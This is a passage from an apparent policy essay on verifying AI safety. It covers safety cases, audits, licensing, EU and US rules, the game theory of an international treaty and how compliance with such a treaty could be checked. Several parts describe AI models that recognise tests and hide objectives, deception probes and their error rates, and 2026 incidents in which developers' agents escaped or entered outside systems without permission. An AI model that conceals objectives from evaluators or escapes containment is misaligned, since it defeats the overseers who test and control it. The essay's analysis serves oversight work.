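If the model recognizes 99.9% of the tests (r = 99.9%), three million trials set an upper limit of one in 1,000 on the failure rate, instead of one in a million. If it recognizes every test, the trials set no limit. The tester usually doesn't know r, and a model trying to pass the tests has a reason to hide that it recognizes them.

In their position paper *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that new AI rules increasingly call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives and won't escape human control. Tests can't distinguish a model that conceals an objective during them from one that never had one, because both leave the same record. Seth and Sankarapu accept that tests are often adequate for narrower claims, such as a limit on bias.

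Researchers compared 21 laws, guidelines and company frameworks with the access that independent evaluators usually get. They judged that the EU's duties for the riskiest general-purpose models are partly checkable, and that California's frontier AI law requires access evaluators don't currently have. They checked only four of the 21 against the original texts, including the EU and California rules.

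The logical point seems right to me, but the claim about the law is easier to dispute. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that a company may satisfy a law with documents and its own statements. Such a law accepts weak evidence rather than requiring impossible evidence, so the company can comply fully while nobody knows whether its model has a hidden objective.

Their remedy is for evaluators to look inside the model as well. One tool is a linear probe, a simple formula that estimates from the model's internal activity whether the model is being deceptive. In a study they cite, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. But if one answer in 10,000 is deceptive, a million answers would produce at best about 100 correct alarms, along with about 10,000 false ones.

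Seth and Sankarapu therefore want evaluators to combine a probe with two other checks. One disables parts of the model to see whether the behavior changes, and the other compares the model before and after safety training. Evaluators would reproduce the developer's results on a secure computer that keeps the weights secret. Probes and smaller versions of the second check are feasible for models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, but the full set isn't yet feasible for the largest ones. Seth and Sankarapu concede that research on the internal workings of models is not mature enough to close the gap on its own.

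### Arguing that a system is safe enough

A developer can combine several kinds of imperfect evidence in a safety case, the kind of structured argument that Britain's Ministry of Defence adopted in place of compulsory proofs. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) says developers of frontier models should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, and suggests safety cases as one way to do it.

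Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, divide a safety case into claims, evidence, and arguments that connect the two. For a delivery robot on a university campus, the main claim might be that it is safe enough to carry parcels there. The developer could support it with smaller claims:

- The speed limiter never outputs more than 30 kilometers per hour. The evidence is the two-case proof.
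- The robot runs exactly that limiter, and its motor obeys it. The evidence is an inspection and measurements of the motor.
- From 30 kilometers per hour, the robot stops within 9 meters of starting to brake. The evidence is a series of brake tests in wet and dry weather.
- The robot detects a person 15 meters away. The evidence is a large number of random trials on campus.

All these claims could be true and the robot could still hit a child who steps out from behind a parked car 5 meters ahead, because the argument assumes that people are visible from 15 meters. A reviewer who reads the whole case might notice this assumption, but a program that checks the proof cannot.

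In the example, the proof fully supports the safety case's first claim. The second claim is that the proof's assumptions hold, and it needs separate evidence. Lee and colleagues list seven families of evidence, including formal methods, experiments, expert judgment and data from real use. A regulator that accepts safety cases can therefore accept a proof where one is available and other evidence where it isn't.

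For a frontier model, the most useful proof might be about the computer that contains it. A developer could try to prove that the computer's one outside connection passes on only requests from a fixed list. The proof would cover every message the model could send, so it would hold even if the model behaved well in tests and then tried to get out, a case that tests are poor at catching. The developer would still need evidence that there is no other way out and that the listed requests are harmless. An assumption of this kind failed when OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026.

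Safety cases come from industries with more predictable products. Lee and colleagues point out that engineers design an aircraft to a specification and know many of the ways it can fail, whereas developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. If a hospital builds a tool on another company's model, the supplier may also change the model without notice, leaving the hospital with a safety case for a system it no longer uses. The company that wants to release a product also usually writes its safety case.

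### OpenAI's rules for training

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI extended the idea from deployment to training. It wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that "structured safety documentation should be required" before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) continues. OpenAI would ideally like this documentation to amount to a full safety case, but it calls that "an aspirational north star" and doubts that anyone can yet make such cases as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

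The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment inside or outside the company, according to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* in The Indian Express. They recommend that developers set limits that block further progress and track whether models recognize tests.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by Bu (卜), describes the review process for a training run's safety case. A member of another team looks for flaws in the case and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. If someone finds a problem that undermines the case, such as a new security vulnerability, the company must be ready to pause all affected training. Training also stops automatically if nobody responds to an urgent alert in time.

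The dissenting report sensibly addresses the problem of developers arguing their own case, but everyone with a veto works for OpenAI. The guidelines do call for giving auditors enough access to check the safety case. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi judges that the plan would be far better than current practice if OpenAI fully carried it out, though perhaps still not enough. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases.

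### Outside auditors

An auditor can correct for a developer's bias only with enough access. An auditor who can only send prompts to a model faces the same limits as any other tester. One with internal documents can check whether the company followed its own procedures, and one with the weights can look for signs of deception inside the model. Seth and Sankarapu report that evaluators such as the UK AI Security Institute, METR and Apollo Research already examine models before release under voluntary agreements, but these agreements mostly let them study behavior.

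A narrow audit can be quick. Seth and Sankarapu hope that by 2028 a developer could give EU regulators a certificate from a 72-hour audit that repeats a few specific measurements. A general judgment that a model is safe would need far more than such an audit.

Even an audit that finds faults may change nothing. In *AI Deployment Authorisation*, Saparning (2026) complains that companies commission their own auditors, that auditors use different methods, and that a system can pass an audit and later break the law. He concludes that regulators need the power to refuse permission to deploy.

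### Licenses

A licensing requirement keeps a system out of use until the regulator approves it, which puts the burden of proof on the developer, as Russell wants. A verification requirement is a licensing requirement under which the regulator accepts only a formal proof as evidence.

Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article, argues for public licensing by comparing AI with a chemical plant. If the plant explodes, insurance and compensation funds can pay the victims. Nobody can compensate for a catastrophe that threatens humanity, so the law has to require independent tests beforehand and provide the power to halt deployment. This is a good reason to require permission in advance, but it doesn't settle which evidence the regulator should accept.

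Saparning offers a formula for that decision. A system gets five scores from 0 to 100, for risk, alignment, effects on third parties, human control and ease of auditing. In the strictest version, every score has to reach a threshold, so a system with four scores of 95 and one of 60 would fail a threshold of 70. The regulator could revoke the license after an accident.

Saparning defines the risk score in the formula as the expected probability and severity of harm, so as written, a more dangerous system would reach the threshold more easily. He presumably intends the scale to run the other way. But even with that fixed, the regulator would need a reliable way to measure alignment, which tests have failed to provide.

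Getting a license can also take much longer than gathering the evidence for it. The history of drug approval suggests that part of the delay depends on how many reviewers the government hires.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a general licensing system. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or law enforcement, must complete a conformity assessment before putting them on the market. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) explains that the provider either does the assessment itself or goes to an independent organization called a notified body, depending on the system. The paper also translates the Act's broad duties into specific checks. Some concern procedures, such as whether a person can override the system, and others are tests, such as simulated attacks.

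An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 delayed these duties until December 2, 2027 for some systems and August 2, 2028 for others, according to the *National Law Review*.

The Act has separate duties for general-purpose models. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations is presumed to pose systemic risk unless its developer shows otherwise. Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them (including with simulated attacks), reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft, but they don't need a regulator's approval before release.

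California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. It followed SB 1047, a stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Seth and Sankarapu criticize SB 53 for keeping the earlier bill's concern with catastrophe while dropping its outside checks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May (OpenAI, 2026), explains how the company's practices fit both the EU's and California's rules. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also relies mainly on published safety plans and incident reports.

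The US government has no equivalent law. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on what they call "super intelligence" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes the accord's four layers: technical controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the company's board. The accord doesn't name a common auditor or a standard way to test models, so two companies could both comply while undergoing very different audits.

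Federal officials also review some models before release. An executive order in June 2026 set up an officially voluntary testing program. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, an essay by a former White House staff member, said the program was in effect a licensing system. It argued that nobody, including the government, knew what a developer had to do to get approval, and predicted that officials would therefore keep refusing. That prediction was too pessimistic, since the government lifted its restrictions on Claude Fable 5 after 18 days. But the complaint about missing criteria is fair, because a developer that fails a published test at least knows what to fix.

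None of these laws, accords or reviews requires a formal proof, though a developer could offer one as part of its evidence under the EU rules.

Companies are proposing stricter standards themselves. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi. InfoCom's Greek news report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (December 1, 2026) described a proposal from OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, for shared limits on how capable models may become. Each company would have to show that it has adequate safeguards before its models cross a limit. For the first limit, the main question would be whether people can still monitor what the model is doing.

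OpenAI would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories would find it hard to compare their scores, and that perplexity doesn't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't check the scores OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code. The proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what part governments would play.

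## Could the risk from AI justify a treaty?

Limits that a few companies set for themselves don't bind their competitors, and a national law stops at the border. Some researchers and campaigners conclude that governments need a treaty. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Advanced AI could cause enormous harm, up to human extinction.
2. That harm would cross borders.
3. National rules can't prevent it, because developers can move abroad or foreign rivals can race ahead.
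4. Therefore states need a binding agreement.

The case for a treaty rests on harms that cross borders, and only some harms from AI do. A biased hiring program mostly hurts people in the country where employers use it, and that country can ban it. But a virus designed with AI, or an AI system that spreads across the internet, could reach people whose governments had no say in its development.

On the third premise, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China also paused but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. A national pause could still be useful if developers needed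 only a few months to fix a known fault, but it would fail if they needed decades, which Scher and colleagues consider possible.

A large country can also extend its rules abroad by controlling access to its market. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports that French President Emmanuel Macron wants companies to accept AI security principles before they can sell in a market. This gives companies a reason to comply, but it offers little protection against a dangerous system that nobody is trying to sell.

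Even if all three premises are true, a treaty helps only if it changes what states do, and that depends on what each would gain by racing.

### When would a state race?

Suppose two states can each race to build superintelligence or hold back. The numbers here are invented. A state that races alone gains an advantage worth 30 points, and the other loses 20. If both race, neither gains an advantage. Each state would lose 100 points in a catastrophe, which has a 10% probability if one state races and 20% if both do, because they take fewer precautions.

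| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −30, B: 20 |
| **A races** | A: 20, B: −30 | A: −20, B: −20 |

A state that races alone gets 30 points minus 10% of 100, which is 20. A does better by racing whether B holds back (20 instead of 0) or races (−20 instead of −30). B faces the same choice, so both race and get −20, although both would have got 0 if they had both held back.

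A promise to hold back doesn't change this, because each state would still gain by breaking it. But suppose that under a treaty, a state that cheats has an 80% chance of being caught and losing 40 points to sanctions. The expected penalty is 32, so racing alone is now worth 20 − 32 = −12, and both states prefer to hold back. In this example, the treaty works if the chance of being caught multiplied by the points lost is more than 20. If inspectors would catch only 40% of cheats, the sanctions would have to take away more than 50 points.

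The result also depends on how dangerous the states think racing is. If they put the risk at 40% with one racer and 50% with two, racing alone is worth 30 − 40 = −10, which is worse than holding back together. Each state would then hold back if it trusted the other to do the same. If the other raced, it would race too, because racing would give it −50 and holding back would give it −60. These states would need a treaty mainly to reassure each other, so monitoring would matter more to them than sanctions.

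A treaty is easier to keep if governments are more afraid of the technology. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) makes a similar point by comparing AI with nuclear weapons. A nuclear weapon gives its owner an advantage over rivals, whereas a superintelligence that nobody can control would kill its makers too. But a government may not share this fear if it believes it can control its own superintelligence.

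Manheim (2026) warns in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* that this temptation would make any AI treaty unstable. He proposes a public agreement that nobody should profit from breaking such a treaty. A future superintelligence would know about the agreement and, if it shared human values, might refuse to reward those who broke the treaty to build it. In the example, that possibility would reduce the 30 points a state hopes to gain. The agreement wouldn't deter a government that expected its AI to follow orders regardless. Manheim thinks building such an AI would be self-defeating, but a government confident enough to break the treaty may disagree.

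Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thinks AI companies exaggerate the problem. According to a Czech news report, SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, he said they could simply stop on their own. The table gives some support for this view. If both sides are racing and one stops, it loses 10 points but the other gains 40. Someone who cared equally about both sides would therefore stop, but a government that answers only to its own citizens probably wouldn't.

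States could also deter each other without a treaty. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund promotes a strategy called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which any state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance can expect others to sabotage it. The threat of sabotage would replace a treaty's sanctions. But states would still have to find out what their rivals were building, and sabotage could start a war.

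### How strong is the evidence of risk?

Much of the debate relies on surveys of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes the latest survey, conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. Respondents gave a median probability of 10%, and a mean of 18%, that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median was 5% a year earlier.

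AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses, and about 10% responded. It thinks the sample probably has too few researchers from frontier AI companies, because those companies now publish less in the venues where it found names. The answers also predate every model released in 2025 and 2026.

Estimates varied widely around the median. Hanania points out in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of respondents gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more, and he concludes that the field can't agree on anything. Answers to another part of the survey suggest that many respondents don't have a settled view of the future. Their median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042, but their median date for the automation of every occupation was 2098, even though machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation.

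Estimates of the risk also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who came to a discussion at Harvard gave a median estimate of about 50% before it started, ten times the researchers' median in 2023. People who worry about AI are probably more likely to attend such an event.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asks about a disaster in which AI kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. In May and June 2026, the median expert on its panel put the probability of this happening by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly, and at 10% if AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk by leaving society less time to adapt.

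The panel thought smaller disasters much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. Some events of that size could justify international cooperation, like that on air safety, even if extinction never became a realistic danger.

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, has estimated a 10% to 20% chance that AI will end humanity within thirty years, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal*. Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction above 10% within a decade, according to Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Hubinger's estimate is higher, because Hinton's would imply only about 3.5% to 7% per decade if the risk stayed the same every year.

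In September 2026 Hinton called a 10% risk within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate," but he also said "Nobody knows how to estimate it," according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of the chance of doom from below 0.01%, by the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The people on the list don't all mean the same thing by doom, but that can't explain a gap this large.

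Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* criticizes journalists for assuming that the people who make AI must know best. The criticism is fair, because training models teaches people things outsiders don't know, including how models misbehave, but doesn't make them experts on how governments and societies would respond to a crisis. It is harder to argue that AI developers are exaggerating the risk to sell their products, since Hinton resigned from Google to speak more freely.

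There is also some direct evidence from several incidents in 2026, in which AI agents belonging to leading developers entered outside computer systems without permission. The incidents show that developers can lose control of their systems and that outsiders can suffer as a result, which are two parts of the argument for a treaty. They are much weaker evidence of a risk of extinction, since the agents did nothing close to that scale of damage. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, worries that a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months, according to an opinion article in Common Dreams. But this is a forecast, as is every other claim about damage on that scale.

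### What justified earlier treaties?

Governments have signed treaties to restrain other dangerous technologies. Those cases differ in how certain the harm was, how much countries gave up by accepting limits, and whether they had an alternative to the technology.

**The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty** opened for signature in 1968. Nobody doubted the harm nuclear weapons could do, because the United States had destroyed two Japanese cities with them in 1945. Most countries gave up little by joining, since they had no such weapons and little prospect of building them. The five that had already tested them could keep them while promising to negotiate disarmament. As Scher explains, the other countries got access to nuclear power in return for agreeing not to have nuclear weapons. Many of them could also rely on an ally's weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel wanted their own and never joined.

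**The Biological Weapons Convention** followed in 1972. The harm was fairly certain, since everyone knew that epidemics can kill millions. Countries lost little by giving up the weapons because they are slow, hard to aim and liable to infect the side that uses them. The United States had already renounced them on its own in 1969. Armies had plenty of other weapons, and scientists could continue peaceful research on diseases. Even so, the Soviet Union signed the treaty and then ran a huge secret biological weapons program.

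**The Montreal Protocol** of 1987 limited CFCs, ozone-damaging chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. Governments signed it before scientists had firmly established that CFCs were causing the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Scher puts the market for CFCs at around $10 billion, so limiting them had a real but bearable cost. Chemical companies were also developing substitutes, so people could expect to keep their refrigerators.

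AI compares badly with all three. The harm that most worries supporters of a treaty has never happened, so it is less certain than the harm from a nuclear bomb. Restraint would also cost more. Scher contrasts the CFC market with the AI chip maker Nvidia, which was worth $4 trillion in 2025. A company's value isn't the same as a market's size, but AI is clearly the bigger business. AI also has only partial substitutes. People could keep using current models under the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, but nothing would replace a future system that could cure most diseases.

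AI also differs politically from nuclear weapons. Governments own nuclear weapons, whereas private companies build most advanced AI, and the same abilities make AI both useful and dangerous. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* argues that leaders feel less urgency about information technologies because the harms are intangible and the uses varied, and even less if controls would mean giving up a national advantage.

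The ozone case does suggest a way to begin. In The Korea Times, Nicolas Miailhe, who organizes diplomatic meetings on AI safety, recalls that an earlier agreement, the Vienna Convention of 1985, established only common definitions and a forum for comparing data, with no limits on the chemicals. Researchers announced the ozone hole seven weeks later, and within about two years governments had turned the agreement into a binding treaty. Miailhe wants countries to start with shared definitions and voluntary steps on AI too.

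Work on something like a treaty may be under way. On November 23, 2026, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged countries to develop a framework within a year for managing AI risks, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He also asked for independent oversight and more openness about serious incidents and near misses. The summit did not aim to produce a treaty or binding rules, as Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* notes.

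This approach is risky because it relies on a warning that people can survive. Scientists could measure the ozone layer as it gradually thinned. Some of the Forecasting Research Institute's panelists expect smaller AI disasters to prompt governments to act before a global one. If they are wrong, the first undeniable evidence could be the global disaster.

### Objections to a treaty

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to basing policy on estimates like Hinton's. In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that nothing in the past resembles human extinction by AI, so its probability can't be estimated the way an insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. There is also no theory of AI comparable to the physics that helps scientists estimate the risk from asteroids, so the estimates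 rest on personal judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor think a democratic state shouldn't limit people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, since the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and far less deadly. This doesn't answer the objection, because engineers can calculate much of a reactor's risk from records of how its parts fail, and nobody has such records for superintelligence.

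A better reply is that rejecting a treaty also requires a judgment that the risk is low enough to accept. The earlier break-even calculation showed that even a small reduction in risk can outweigh a short delay, so governments don't need to know whether the risk is 5% or 20%. But they do need reasons to think that it is well above LeCun's figure and that a treaty would reduce it. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a survey average can't provide those reasons, though arguments about how AI systems behave and evidence such as the 2026 incidents might.

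Narayanan and Kapoor also object more broadly, in two essays for the Knight First Amendment Institute. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that AI is likely to change society as earlier technologies did, and that drastic measures against superintelligence could make things much worse. They would rather make society resilient. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, their follow-up, calls nonproliferation "brittle" because it depends on a single chokepoint. If one group evades a ban on powerful models, for example, only the hospitals that have secured their software are still protected.

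AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's view that advanced AI will spread slowly, that its progress has strict speed limits, and that people can control it safely without getting its goals right. Much of the disagreement is about speed. Governments can improve their defenses by learning from early harms if those harms grow gradually, but not if a system can go from useful to uncontrollable in a few months. Improving defenses makes sense in either case, and a treaty wouldn't prevent it. The choice is harder for the more burdensome parts of a treaty, such as a halt to new training, which would be a serious mistake if Narayanan and Kapoor are right.

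Others worry about who would run the treaty. Under Scher and colleagues' plan, the United States and China would govern it through a council that could admit other countries later. According to The Korea Times, the US has roughly 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China has 15% and the European Union has about 5%. A ban on large training runs would let the leading countries keep their current models while stopping everyone else from building equivalents. Scher and colleagues also concede that their agreement would create some opportunities for authoritarian rule. At the summit in Barbados, Prime Minister Mia Mottley said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms, according to Xinhua.

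But power is becoming concentrated even without a treaty. Guterres warned at the same summit that two countries and a limited number of companies hold the ability to turn AI into a weapon, dpa-AFX reports. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that, if AI progresses rapidly, two of the eight democracies among today's ten largest economies will have become authoritarian by 2040. Like the nuclear treaty, an AI treaty could also offer poorer countries something in return, such as the regional pools of AI chips that summit participants proposed. Those countries would then have to trust the leading states to keep supplying the chips.

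Finally, critics fear that honest countries would hold back while cheats took the lead, as the Soviet Union tried to do with biological weapons. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argues in Persuasion that a secret AI project would be easier to find than these critics assume. One company in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, using machines from a single Dutch company, and the largest data centers use as much power as small cities. He expects secret projects to become harder to find as chips and algorithms improve, and monitoring might become impossible within a few years. If so, a treaty would have to come soon, before much of the evidence skeptics want is available.

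### From a treaty to a treaty that requires proofs

A government that decides the risk justifies a treaty would still need further reasons to sign one that requires formal proofs. None of the three earlier treaties required anyone to prove that a product was safe. The Montreal Protocol put limits on a list of chemicals, and the Biological Weapons Convention banned germs and toxins for hostile use. Scher and colleagues, who take the risk of extinction very seriously, want to limit the computing power used in training and ban some kinds of research.

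Their plan also covers training, which a verification requirement would not restrict. People who mainly fear losing control of a system before its release therefore have more reason to support limits on training than to support a verification requirement.

Requiring proofs could also make a treaty harder to keep. If nobody can prove the required property, every country loses the benefits of the systems that the treaty covers. Suppose each state in the example loses 15 points this way. Holding back together is then worth −15 instead of 0, while racing alone is still worth 20 before any sanctions. The expected penalty for cheating has to exceed 35 points instead of 20. With an 80% chance of detection, the sanctions would have to take about 44 points from a cheat, up from 25.

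A treaty could reasonably require proofs that take little work to produce and address a danger that crosses borders, such as a proof that DNA synthesis machines refuse any order containing a listed sequence. Requiring a proof that frontier models will not cause a catastrophe would amount to a ban, since nobody can yet produce such a proof. Governments that want a ban would do better to negotiate one openly and agree on what evidence would end it.

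## What would a treaty say, and could compliance be checked?

Three of the treaties researchers have drafted on advanced AI show the main options. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote an agreement that would halt progress toward superintelligence, perhaps for decades. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a shorter treaty with a similar aim. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recommends a conditional treaty that would let developers continue unless officials judged a model too dangerous.

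All three rely on compute thresholds, which are limits on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they use compute as a rough substitute that inspectors can measure.

| | MIRI agreement | Compute cap treaty | Conditional treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
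| What it bans | Superintelligence, and training above a limit | Human-level and superhuman general AI, and any system above a limit | Nothing outright |
| Thresholds, in operations | Ban above 10²⁴ (10²³ for retraining an existing model); approval needed above 10²² | Ban above 10²⁴; safeguards required above 10²¹ | One threshold, set by AI safety institutes |
| Who decides | US and Chinese inspectors | National regulators below the ban; an international agency for lifting it | AI safety institutes |
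| What ends the restriction | No fixed test | "Compelling evidence" of safety | The institutes judge the risk acceptable |
| Research | Bans some work on algorithms and chips | No ban | No ban |

### How the drafts would work

Suppose a company wants to train a model for its delivery robots with 10²³ operations. Under the MIRI agreement, it would first have to submit its training code, its data and an estimate of the operations needed. Inspectors from the United States and China would visit the site and check that the company was using only methods from an approved list. Both countries would have to agree in writing, so either could stop the project. The treaty's technical body could also pause the training later if the model showed worrying abilities.

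The company might avoid some of this because the technical body can exempt activities it considers safe, such as work on self-driving vehicles and medical technology. Exempt projects could even exceed 10²⁴ operations.

Miotti's treaty leaves projects of this size to national governments. The company would have to show that it followed rules such as those on information security, risk assessment and outside audits. Under the conditional treaty, AI safety institutes (government bodies that test AI models) would examine the model periodically during development if it was above their threshold. If they weren't convinced the risk was acceptable, the government would have to pause the project.

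The bans at 10²⁴ would affect many models that people already use. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had exceeded that limit by mid-2025. Their agreement lets people keep running these models, partly because anyone can download some of them and no government could recover every copy. Miotti's treaty bans possession and use as well as development, and has no exception for older models, so as written it would outlaw all of them.

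The conditional treaty is the least disruptive but depends heavily on the institutes' judgment. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British institute's view that its tests can't certify a system as safe. Secrecy may also prevent institutes from fully testing foreign models. China would then have to accept an American institute's verdict on an American model, and the United States would have to accept a Chinese institute's verdict on a Chinese model.

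### Why one draft restricts research

Better algorithms let developers train an equally capable model with less computing power. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed falls by a factor of three each year. After three years, a model that once took 10²⁴ operations would take

10²⁴ / 3³ ≈ 4 × 10²².

The MIRI agreement is meant to prevent this by banning research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or cheaper to train. It would also restrict work on more efficient AI chips and on ways to train a model across many scattered sites. Countries would have to prohibit funding, teaching or publishing the banned research, but work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis would remain legal.

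Miotti would instead have governments meet at least once a year to revise the thresholds. At the same rate of progress, they would have to lower the limit from 10²⁴ to 10²¹ within about six years. By then, the ban would cover training runs that a modest laboratory could carry out.

Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea. Such restrictions could also hinder formal verification. Officials might ban work on the conventional programs that Tegmark and Omohundro want to extract from neural networks if those programs were more capable than the networks or cheaper to develop.

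### What would a proof clause say?

These drafts do not require a formal proof to approve a system or lift a ban. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting their restrictions after researchers have a years-long record of solving problems in controlling AI and have agreed on methods that work for superintelligence. They would also want strong controls on misuse and a single, internationally monitored project to develop the technology.

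In Miotti's treaty, the international agency can lift the ban if it has compelling evidence that it can build and deploy the banned systems safely. This is awkward because the agency would be judging its own ability. Scholefield and colleagues come closest to requiring proof. They would let institutes ask for a safety case, and they note that safety cases may eventually include formal proofs.

A treaty that did make proof the test for release would need a clause like this:

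> No Party shall permit the deployment of an AI system above the threshold until the Agency has accepted a proof certificate showing that the system meets the specification in Annex A under the assumptions in Annex B. The certificate shall identify the exact weights and software it covers, and any change to them requires a new certificate. Parties shall let inspectors confirm that the assumptions hold and that the deployed system is the one the certificate identifies.

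The clause's effect depends almost entirely on Annex A, which could make the clause anything from a formality to a ban on frontier models. Governments could therefore all sign the clause while expecting very different results, and the main negotiation would be over the annex.

The rule for changing the annexes would matter nearly as much. The MIRI agreement gives the United States and China each a veto over changes to technical rules. If the same veto applied to Annex A, either country could block a correction after researchers found a dangerous gap in the specification.

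### Finding the chips

The MIRI agreement has the most detailed plan for checking compliance, starting with locating the chips. Within 120 days, each country would have to list every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips and move it to a declared site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would be affected. Countries would update their lists every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips.

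Other countries would look for clusters missing from the lists, and could use satellite images, electricity records, chip sales and interviews with people who build data centers. Scher and colleagues think a site with 100,000 H100s is hard to hide and that intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. Scher and colleagues are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think one with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find.

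They estimate that 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. At that rate, 100 hidden chips could complete a banned training run of 10²⁴ operations in about four months, and 1,000 could do it in 12 days. A cheater could therefore break the limit with a cluster that inspectors might never find.

That isn't necessarily a disaster, because Scher and colleagues set the limit below the level they expect to be dangerous. A run 100 times as large would take the 1,000 chips more than three years, so there would be more time to detect it. But this margin shrinks as algorithms improve, which is why the research ban is so important to their plan.

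New chips are easier to track than old ones because few factories can make them. Inspectors would track each new chip from the factory to a declared data center. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors confirmed it had been destroyed.

### Checking how people use them

At the declared sites, inspectors would need to distinguish training a new model from running an old one. They could install cameras and measure electricity use, heat and network traffic. Operators would also declare what they had run, and inspectors could rerun some of it to check whether the results matched.

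One simple method is to connect the chips with slow cables. With 2025 algorithms, chips training a model together have to exchange far more data than chips running a finished one, so slow cables would prevent large-scale training but let people keep using existing models. If inspectors still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

Some violations, such as a few researchers working on a banned algorithm, would leave little physical trace. To detect these, inspectors could interview researchers, and the United States and China could place auditors inside high-risk organizations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to keep track of many of them.

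Employees could report violations anonymously. Secrecy clauses in their employment contracts wouldn't apply to these reports, and other countries would offer them and their families asylum. These protections matter because an employee may be accusing their own government.

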